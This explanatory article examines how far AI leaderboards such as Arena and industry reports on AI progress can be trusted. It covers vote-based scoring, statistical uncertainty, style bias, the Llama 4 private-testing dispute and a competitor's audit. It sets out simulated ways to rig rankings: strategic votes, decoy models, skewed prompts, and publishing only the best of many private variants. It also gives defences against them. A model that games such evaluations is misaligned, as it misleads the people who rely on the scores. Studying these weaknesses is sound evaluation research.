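# How reliable are third-party AI leaderboards and industry reports on AI progress?

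## What these sources are and who relies on them

Most people outside AI laboratories follow the field's progress through leaderboards and industry reports. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by one or more scores. Industry reports are surveys, market studies and slide decks on the state of the field, mostly from consultancies, investors and research firms. Nearly all of this is grey literature, the librarians' term for reports, web pages and data published outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences. The term does not indicate quality, since it covers careful government papers as well as sales brochures. Journal referees do not check this work first, so it can be published sooner. A leaderboard can list a model within days of its release, long before a journal article about it could appear.

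### Five kinds of source

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by votes. A visitor puts the same question to two unnamed chatbots and picks the better answer, and the operators turn millions of these choices into a score for each model.

A composite index scores models on several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) instead of relying on votes. Its makers weight each model's results and add them into a single number. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. Version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

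Other leaderboards report only one benchmark. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, runs a leaderboard for its AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can carry out tasks across simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce, Slack and similar programs.

Trend databases record facts about AI models, such as who released them and when, so that analysts can track changes over time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, maintains a large one. Its totals depend heavily on what its maintainers decide to count. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites a total of 337 Chinese open models by 2025, based on Epoch AI's data. China's State Council Information Office claimed 1,509. Luong notes that some trackers count every adapted copy of a model as a new one, which can greatly inflate a country's total.

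Consultancies and investors also publish reports on AI progress, and much of their evidence is typically second-hand. One example is *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck of more than 280 pages from the venture capital firm BOND. One of its charts compares the best American and Chinese models by Arena score. BOND took the data from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which had taken it from Arena. Many websites run no tests and just copy other people's scores into their own tables. Finding the same figure in several of these sources therefore doesn't mean it was measured more than once.

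### From task to headline

In *Two Loops*, Luong reported that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, and that Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use. Producing a score like this takes several steps. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, but the steps are the same, and AutomationBench, now part of the index, illustrates them well.

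The first step is writing the tasks, which can be ambiguous or have wrong expected answers. The answers can also leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Artificial Analysis uses 657 AutomationBench tasks that Zapier has kept private. This lowers the risk of leaks, but outsiders cannot check the tasks for mistakes.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools and time limits. In this test, the model gets at most 50 turns per task. A model that would have finished at turn 60 gets no credit for the work it hadn't done by turn 50, though it might have beaten a faster model under a higher limit.

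A program grades this benchmark by inspecting the simulated apps at the end of each task. A model's score is the share of the task's objectives it met, or zero if it broke a guardrail by changing something it was supposed to leave alone. A model that does nine tenths of the work but makes one forbidden change therefore scores the same as a model that does nothing. This rule is defensible for office software, but another tester could have chosen a different one. Some other benchmarks in the index use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and it may favor a certain style or answers from models related to it.

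The Intelligence Index then combines the benchmark scores into a weighted total. AutomationBench counts for 5% of the index, so a model that gains 20 points on it gains one point overall. That 5% weight is a matter of judgment. Two models with the same total can also have quite different scores on individual benchmarks, and a company that wants a model for office chores may care about only one of those benchmarks.

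Published scores have usually lost some of their context. Luong's sentence includes two model names and a number, but not the version of the index. The version matters because in Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), the index of the same name covered a different set of seven benchmarks, and only one of those, Humanity's Last Exam, has a successor among today's nine.

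Press reports add errors of their own. Scientific American, covering an annual report on the AI industry, wrote that Arena's top model had scored about 12% higher than the tenth-ranked one in early 2024. That percentage is meaningless because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, a 130-point lead over a model with 1,100 points is 12%, but adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce that percentage to 6% without changing the ranking or any predicted win rate. Press reports also leave out caveats. *Two Loops* ends with a notice that its release does not necessarily imply the commission's endorsement, but The News International attributed the findings to "a US congressional advisory body".

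Errors can also enter at the last link, the policy document, as the same staff paper shows. Luong wrote, citing The Economist, that a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given "a rough estimate" that 80 percent of US startups build on Chinese models. According to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, the partner, Martin Casado, was talking about startups that pitch to the firm and use open-source models, and later clarified that these were only 20–30% of new applicants. Eighty percent of that group is 16–24% of applicants, so Luong's figure is three to five times too high even for them. Applicants to one fund are also hardly a representative sample of US startups.

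Later sources kept changing what the 80% measured. A month later, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz itself, gave it as a share of "developers building with open source tools". That restored the restriction to open source but widened the group from a fund's applicants to developers in general. By June, *Dream machine* (2026) reported that 80% of startups used open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) of any origin, including Meta's and Mistral's. All these versions seem to come from one investor's remark.

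Ramaswamy and Perault also wrote that open Chinese models made up as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. Their source was *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. The study reports a share of nearly 30% in some weeks, but only of OpenRouter's traffic, which doesn't include people using ChatGPT on their phones.

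### Reliability, validity and independence

Social scientists distinguish two ways a measurement can fail. It can lack reliability, which is how consistent its results would be if someone repeated it, or construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. A construct is a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs.

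A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a firm writes 100 multiple-choice questions on contract law and carelessly makes the right answer the longest option in 90 of them. A one-line program that always picks the longest option will score 90 every time, whoever runs it, even though it contains no legal knowledge.

Repeat runs therefore improve only reliability, and only part of it. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index, has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each of them three times. This reduces the random variation in a model's results on each task, but not the uncertainty from which tasks the test happens to include. For a score near 50%, the standard error from task selection can be as large as √(0.5 × 0.5 / 66), or about six percentage points, so a gap of three or four points between two models on such a test is weak evidence that one is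 better.

Validity requires other evidence. Scores on several tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of other abilities less closely (discriminant validity). Benchmarks often fall short well before that stage. Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that key concepts often lacked a clear definition. They warn that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to policy that lacks robust evidence. These articles had been through review, so the problem is not limited to grey literature.

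"Independent" can also refer to who runs a test, who pays for it, or who owns the questions, and a test that is independent in one of these ways often isn't in another. Zapier owns the tasks in AutomationBench and Artificial Analysis runs them, so no developer of the ranked models does either. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that carries 15% of the index, is Artificial Analysis's own benchmark, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much of the grading, and the index ranks all three companies. Artificial Analysis sensibly uses a panel of judges to reduce favouritism, but those judges still come from companies it ranks. Financial ties are the hardest to see, since a firm can run every test itself and still sell services to the companies it ranks. The least independent scores are those that developers announce after testing their own models. Luong's table of Chinese models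 contains many of these, which Luong marks as self-reported.

### Who relies on them

Banks and forecasters are among those who rely on AI leaderboards. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) is a client note based on Arena's rankings, and it warns that the margins between first and tenth place are often too small to be statistically significant. Forecasters also use leaderboards to determine whether their predictions came true. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Anyone who assigns a probability to that is forecasting a ranking, including any quirks in how its operators compile it, and only indirectly forecasting the state of Chinese AI.

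Legislators hear these numbers from witnesses and the press, and the numbers may not agree. On April 16, 2026, Mahmood (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, by Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. On the same day, Rogelberg (2026) told readers of Fortune that China had nearly closed the performance gap, based on the Arena scores in Stanford's AI Index. These claims can both be right, because Epoch AI's figure is an average delay over three years on a composite index, while the AI Index compared voters' preferences between the latest models. A legislator who saw only the first claim would have a rather different idea of how urgent the matter was from one who saw only the second.

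Congress also cites such evidence in its own reports. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, declared that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by a safe six months in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The chairmen's foreword gives two pieces of test evidence, both about the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An unnamed American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back as too dangerous five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, but that finding compares it only with other open-weight models. The committee's claim may well be true, but its most important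 part is the comparison with the American frontier, and the foreword's only evidence for that is the word of a company that presumably competes with Zhipu.

A small interview study suggests that computer scientists use leaderboards even though they distrust them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts: five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdocs. All eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as rough guides. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space".

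The detailed counts only partly support the headline finding. Sadeghi and colleagues recorded this sceptical but practical attitude in six of the eight interviewees, and found that three used a leaderboard to narrow down their choice of models. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, so it is hard to see how they could have continued using them. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from their colleagues.

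Eight people cannot show how common any of this is. Even if they had been a random sample of all computer scientists, the 95% confidence interval would run from 63% to 100% for a finding shared by all eight, and from 9% to 76% for one shared by three. The sample was not random, one person coded all the interviews, and the study explicitly disclaims any generalisation. It is useful as a description of how somebody can reasonably distrust a ranking and still glance at it.

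The text and the counts agree on one point, that all eight participants preferred vote-based leaderboards to fixed benchmarks. The interviewer had shown them a comparison of the two designs, so several had formed this opinion only minutes earlier. One participant preferred vote-based leaderboards because the votes come from questions that users really ask. Four of the eight wanted to know who the voters were.

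## How leaderboards turn human votes into a ranking

Arena's voters are whoever happens to visit its website. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on the system, reports that about 90,000 people cast some 240,000 votes from April 2023 to January 2024. The founders expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Voters also write the questions, so one vote may be about a poem and the next about a bug in a Python script.

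### From a vote to a score

The platform picks two models to answer each prompt and labels them Model A and Model B. The visitor can choose a winner, call a tie or reject both answers, and can continue the conversation before deciding. The platform reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this keeps people from judging a model by its reputation.

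Arena excludes some votes from its rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a running record of changes to the rankings, describes one filter for prompts repeated too often, which removes about 10% of votes, and another for attempts to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people whose choices look statistically arbitrary.

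Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns the results of paired comparisons into a strength score for each competitor. It works equally well for tennis players and basketball teams. Arena shows the scores in Elo points, a scale best known from chess. If model A has a points and model B has b points, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 10-point lead means winning 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or about 51.4%.

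To find the scores, a computer starts from a guess, works out the probability p that Model A would win each recorded comparison, and adjusts the scores until the votes people actually cast become as probable as possible. In the version that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, set out, the computer maximizes a sum (the log-likelihood) to which each vote adds

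- 2 log p if A won,
- 2 log(1 − p) if B won,
- log p + log(1 − p) if the voter called it a tie.

A tie therefore counts as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A gets 50 votes, B gets 30, and 20 voters choose a tie. A's share is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Arena's operators have also suggested dropping ties, which would give A 50 out of 80 votes, or 62.5%, and a lead of about 89 points. The lead therefore depends on how ties are counted, a choice that few readers of the leaderboard know about.

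Recomputing these scores in Elo points requires the right conversion factor. Statistical software usually fits the model with natural logarithms, so its scores must be multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. Huang and colleagues print a factor of 400, which is correct only for base-10 scores, beside a formula that uses natural logarithms. Using that factor would turn a 10-point lead into a 23-point lead. The slip doesn't affect their results, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the models.

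Arena compares some pairs of models far more often than others, partly because it prioritizes closely matched pairs and partly because new models have had less time to collect votes. It corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. Arena improved the weighting in July 2025, but this also widened the error margins, and more models ended up tied.

### How much a lead is worth

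If two models only ever face each other and no votes are ties, a 10-point lead needs roughly 4,600 votes to be statistically clear. A lead of that size corresponds to a win share of 51.44%, so the 95% interval must extend less than 1.44 percentage points either way to exclude 50%. That distance is 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error of a win share near 50% is √(0.25/n) for n votes. Even with 4,600 votes, a model that truly is 10 points better would show a statistically clear lead only about half the time, because chance often makes the observed lead smaller than the true one. Arena would need about 9,500 direct votes for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

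The scores at the top are close together. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led 427 models with 1,527 points. The runner-up had 1,520, so the rating formula predicts that the leader would win 51.0% of direct comparisons between them. Against the tenth model, which had 1,501, the leader should win only 53.7%. In the category for software and IT services, the leader was one point ahead, 1,549 to 1,548. Confirming a one-point lead from direct comparisons alone would take about 460,000 votes.

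In practice Arena needs fewer direct votes, because each model's results against all the others also help to place it. In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program behind the rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points, give or take 6.5, and the second model has 1,098, give or take 16. These intervals don't overlap, so the leader is clearly ahead. The order further down is much less certain.

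Chiang and colleagues proposed a ranking rule that takes this into account. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In the sample output, xAI's Grok 3 preview has the eighth-highest score, but only two models have intervals entirely above its own, so it ranks third. The rule can tie models whose scores differ by a statistically significant amount, because their intervals can still overlap slightly, as happens in the same output with the second model and OpenAI's o3. But a reader who ignores the intervals and ranks models by score alone will far more often make the opposite mistake of treating models as different when the difference is not significant.

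### A handful of votes can decide first place

Error margins describe how much the scores would vary if Arena collected a fresh set of votes in the same way. Huang and colleagues ran a harsher test, looking for the smallest number of existing votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every combination, because there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two of the 57,477 votes in their Arena dataset. Instead, they used a linear approximation to estimate how strongly each vote affects the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the most influential votes and recomputed all the scores exactly, so any change of leader they report is certain. A ranking that passes the test may still be fragile, because the approximation can miss some cases.

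Removing just two votes, 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote moves the scores in proportion to how surprising its result is. A model with a 300-point lead is expected to win 85% of the time, so a loss lowers its score with a weight of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

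The leader was much harder to change on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert voters. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.7%) to do so. They suggest that the expert voters and better questions explain this. That is plausible, but human expertise can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%) when a language model did the judging. Removing only 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the leader of a basketball ranking, even though game results don't depend on voters' judgment. A ranking is fragile whenever the top two are close, however good the data. MT-bench has only six models, and its leader may simply have been further ahead.

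This is a worst-case test, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result means that the order of two nearly equal models can depend on a couple of unusual votes. It is not evidence that anyone has tampered with Arena or that the first-placed model might really belong in 30th place. Arena's interval-based ranks don't fully solve the problem, because Huang and colleagues also found arenas where the sole leader under that rule no longer led alone after a small share of votes was removed. A bet on which company will top Arena at the end of the year therefore depends a good deal on luck, even if every model's score is about right.

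### Why a model's score depends on its rivals

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single score, but these scores can't always match voters' real preferences. On a leaderboard with three models, for example, voters might prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A's two results would imply that B beats C only about 55% of the time, so no set of three scores can match all these results.

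When every pair has the same number of votes, the fit ranks models by their average win rate, which is 57.5% for A and 60% for B. B comes first, although voters who compare the two directly prefer A. If the operators remove C, A comes first, even though voters' opinions of A and B haven't changed.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a known weakness of the Borda count, an election rule in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Under this rule, adding or removing a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. Earlier theoretical work had shown that Bradley–Terry scores implicitly follow the same rule.

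Adding models to a leaderboard can change how the others rank, even without any bad intent. In a public Arena dataset of 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues left out one family of models at a time and compared how the remaining models ranked among themselves. Including a single family moved some of the others by as much as four places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement. Arena's live leaderboard also uses votes on retired models that it no longer lists. These votes make the scores more precise, but readers can't see every model that influenced the scores.

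### How far manipulation could move a model

A dishonest company can exploit the same dependence. Fleisig and colleagues simulated three kinds of manipulation on the same dataset of over 100,000 votes. In the first, people vote to help a favourite instead of expressing their real preferences. This raised models by up to 20 places with the most effective method and up to 15 with a less demanding one. In the second, a company submits extra models whose presence helps its own. In the third, supporters ask mostly questions that suit their favourite. The second and third each raised models by up to 15 places, and combining the two raised one model by 45.

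These are the largest gains, and typical ones were smaller. Extra models usually raised a model by one to seven places, and even the combined attack raised only nine of the 55 models by more than ten. Models with many rivals just above them are the easiest to move, because a few more points put them ahead of the whole group. The top ten models on the current text leaderboard are only 26 points apart, so a jump of several places there could reflect a tiny change in score.

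The simulations also assumed that attackers could add many votes, up to 10,000, or about 10% of the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, 10% would be more than 900,000 votes. The researchers consider their attacks realistic mainly for leaderboards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search, and for ethical reasons they didn't try them on any live ranking. But close contests may take fewer votes to rig. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

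Some proposed defences are simple. Arena could require voters to log in, look for people whose votes always help the same model, and stop visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting. It could also refuse batches of near-identical models and give each type of question a fixed share of the total, so that a flood of prompts in one language would have little effect.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the formula that gives wins by strong models more weight than wins by weak ones. The weighting is based on Nauru's elections, which use a version of the Borda count in which a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point. At the best setting, the largest gain from extra models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. The new formula also reordered nearly 3% of all pairs of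 models when nobody was cheating.

### What voters reward

An honest vote can still reward the wrong thing. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, tried to separate what models write from how they write it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as a relative difference. For length this is

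(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 40 words against 20 count as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one. The fit then estimates how much each feature helps an answer to win, and the models' scores reflect whatever the features don't explain.

Length mattered most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features have a standard deviation of one, as is usual when statisticians normalize them, then an answer whose length advantage is one standard deviation gains about 43 Elo points. For comparison, 26 points now separate first place from tenth. The adjustment changed the overall ranking considerably, especially for small models that wrote at length:

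| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Several models share a rank because the ranking allows ties. Formatting could matter more than its small coefficients suggest, because adjusting for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus to eighth, while adjusting for length alone raised it only to 14th.

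The adjustment can also overcorrect. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and better, and the adjustment will attribute some of that quality to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials, which could isolate the effect of length by varying it while keeping the content the same. The adjusted ranking is therefore best read alongside the unadjusted one. If a model ranks high in both, style is unlikely to be the reason.

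In April 2025 the operators added controls for emojis and tone. A language model classified each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Much of this apparently came from other differences between the answers, because when all the factors were fitted together, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect of their own. Even so, with the new controls, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for chat, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

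In August 2025 Arena switched off the style adjustment for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. It has also corrected for biases unrelated to the answers. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit, much as LMSYS had done for length.

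None of these terms measures whether an answer is true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying bias in how these judges treated factual errors.

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data for evaluating AI models and so competes with Arena, is the harshest critic of Arena's voters. In an undated essay, it reported that its staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes they reviewed. It accused voters of skimming for two seconds and rewarding length, bold text, emojis and confidence. In one of its examples, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

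Surge AI attributes this vote to the wrong answer's confident tone. That is possible, but we can't tell from one vote whether the tone or some other difference between the answers was responsible. The 52% is also hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If most of the 500 comparisons were between strong models with similar answers, two careful readers would often disagree too. Arena's own regression found that emojis had almost no effect.

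The founders' evidence that voters are reliable is better documented, but weaker than it looks. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley check 160 past comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts online. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. However, every comparison set GPT-4 Turbo against one of two much weaker models, and both voters and students chose GPT-4 Turbo more than three quarters of the time. Leaving ties aside, people who chose it that often but otherwise voted at random would agree in 67% to 75% of cases. The check therefore shows that voters notice large differences in quality, but provides little evidence about how well they judge the close contests at the top of the leaderboard.

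The effect of bad votes depends on whether they are random or biased. Suppose careful voters would prefer A to B 60% of the time, but half of all voters click at random. A's share falls to 55% and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 35, but with enough votes A still comes first. A shared taste for long or confident answers, however, raises the score of every model that writes them. More votes make that inflated score more precise but don't correct it.

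## Private testing before release and the dispute over its effect

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see how each one scores, and then release whichever they prefer, while the other scores stay private. This selective publication tends to make the published score too high, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The winner may also just be the version that best suits voters' taste for long or confident answers. The practice became controversial in April 2025, when Arena ranked a model that Meta had not released.

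### The Llama 4 case

Meta announced two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, in *The Llama 4 herd* on April 5, 2025. Maverick ranked second on Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison at first thought this was the rank of the downloadable model. He then added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, saying he had missed that the announcement credited the Arena score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version".

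Within days, Arena publicly criticized Meta, saying the company "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was a version customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

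Arena then tested the version that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reproduces a user's post putting it in 32nd place. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models on a composite index at the time of its release. The two lists include different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but both are well below second place.

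Arena's original score may well have been accurate for the model its voters saw, but readers took it as a score for a different model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun admitted the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

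### An audit by a competitor

Weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere had several of its own language models on the leaderboard. The authors disclose this and say they began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Cohere's interest in the outcome is a good reason to read the findings alongside Arena's reply, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

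The audit used records of about two million comparisons and leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 providers. These records leave out private models, so Singh and colleagues looked for them with a script that collected about 150 comparisons a day between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model to identify itself. Arena's filter for such questions should have kept the script from affecting the rankings.

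The script found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. No academic laboratory had any. The count is approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on one or two answers. The script could also miss models. It identified six from Cohere, while Arena counted nine over a slightly longer period, and it never identified the makers of 14 others. Arena didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its reply. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats it, although its abstract refers to Meta only as "one provider".

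Singh and colleagues call the practice an undisclosed policy. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena had capacity for. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the published rules hadn't made this clear. A small laboratory could have read them without realizing it had the option, so this part of the criticism largely holds.

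### How much luck adds

For luck alone, the two sides' numbers are surprisingly close. In the Bradley–Terry model, each vote between two equally strong models adds 0.25 units of information about the difference between them. After n votes, the standard error is therefore 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to Elo points:

standard error = 347.4 / √n

With 3,000 votes, this comes to 6.3 points.

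If a company enters 50 identical copies of a model, each receives 3,000 votes, and the company publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 14 points too high on average. This is because the highest of 50 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points because they use the approximation √(2 ln N) for the highest of N draws, which is somewhat too large at N = 50. Arena ran its own simulation and got about 11 points. Any of these figures would matter near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together.

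Cohere also tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the paper had left out the error margins. Arena's figures were 1,069, give or take 27, and 1,054, with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. Those margins imply a standard error of about 17 points for the difference, so a gap of this size is ordinary for identical models.

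Arena is right that the result does not indicate a fault in its scoring. But a company that publishes only its best score exploits ordinary chance differences. With margins that wide, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the score by about seven points on average.

The much larger figure of 100 points came from a simulation in which the variants differed in true score. Singh and colleagues drew each variant's true score from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and found that the best of ten was about 100 points above the average. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, correctly objects that the result depends entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The paper's appendix describes the same simulation as producing a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a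 standard deviation of only 27.

The paper's only real measurement of such a difference comes from two versions of a larger Cohere model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If those scores were as uncertain as the smaller model's, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. But one pair of models is far too little evidence to establish a typical spread. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that private testing adds 100 points, although a gain well above Arena's figure of 11 is plausible when a company tests versions that differ.

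An example in the paper's appendix assumes a standard deviation of 20 points between the variants' true scores. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the exact averages for the highest of N draws give these gains over the average variant, in Elo points:

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they differ | Part due to real differences | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
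| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

True differences between the variants have a variance of 20², or 400, and chance adds about 40, so on average 400/440, or 91%, of the winner's lead is real. Luck contributes less here than it does among identical copies because a variant that is truly ahead usually wins anyway. A company that tests 27 quite different models, as Meta may have done, therefore gains mostly by finding one that voters really prefer.

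### Why fresh votes don't settle the matter

As new votes come in, they gradually shrink any error in a model's score that came from luck. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes left its score 14 points too high. Another 3,000 votes would halve the error on average, because nothing biases the new votes in the same direction. After 27,000 new votes, about 1.4 points would remain. Arena could remove the error at once by discarding the votes from before the release, but the score would then have a wider margin of error until enough new votes came in.

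In the last row of the table, 43 points come from real differences, and more votes will not remove them. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that this isn't bias, since helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena made the same argument in a statement quoted by The Decoder, writing that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

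This defence is good if an Arena score measures only what voters like, but weaker if readers take the score as a measure of ability. If 50 versions of a model knew the same facts and made the same mistakes, but differed in how long their answers were and how cheerful they sounded, one would win by a real margin that stayed the same however many people voted, despite being no more capable than the rest. Its score would be reliable but would have little construct validity as a measure of ability. The experimental Maverick was probably such a case, given how its answers looked and how far the released version fell. Arena's style adjustment corrects for some of this, but only for the features it includes.

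In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed by Arena's first response, in which Arena emphasized that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. That rule stops a company from advertising the score of one variant while releasing another, but the company can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. Willison asked for a footnote to each top score, giving the number of variants the company had tested and how the others scored. A footnote showing 20 variants within a few points of the winner would probably mean that the company has a strong family of models. If it showed the winner 40 points ahead of the rest, readers would want to know what was different about that variant.

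### Who gets the voters' questions

Each private test also gives large companies more of the questions voters ask. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends it. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from its model's comparisons. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 downloadable models with more restrictive licences had received 29.7% between them, and that 41 with fully open licences had received 8.9%.

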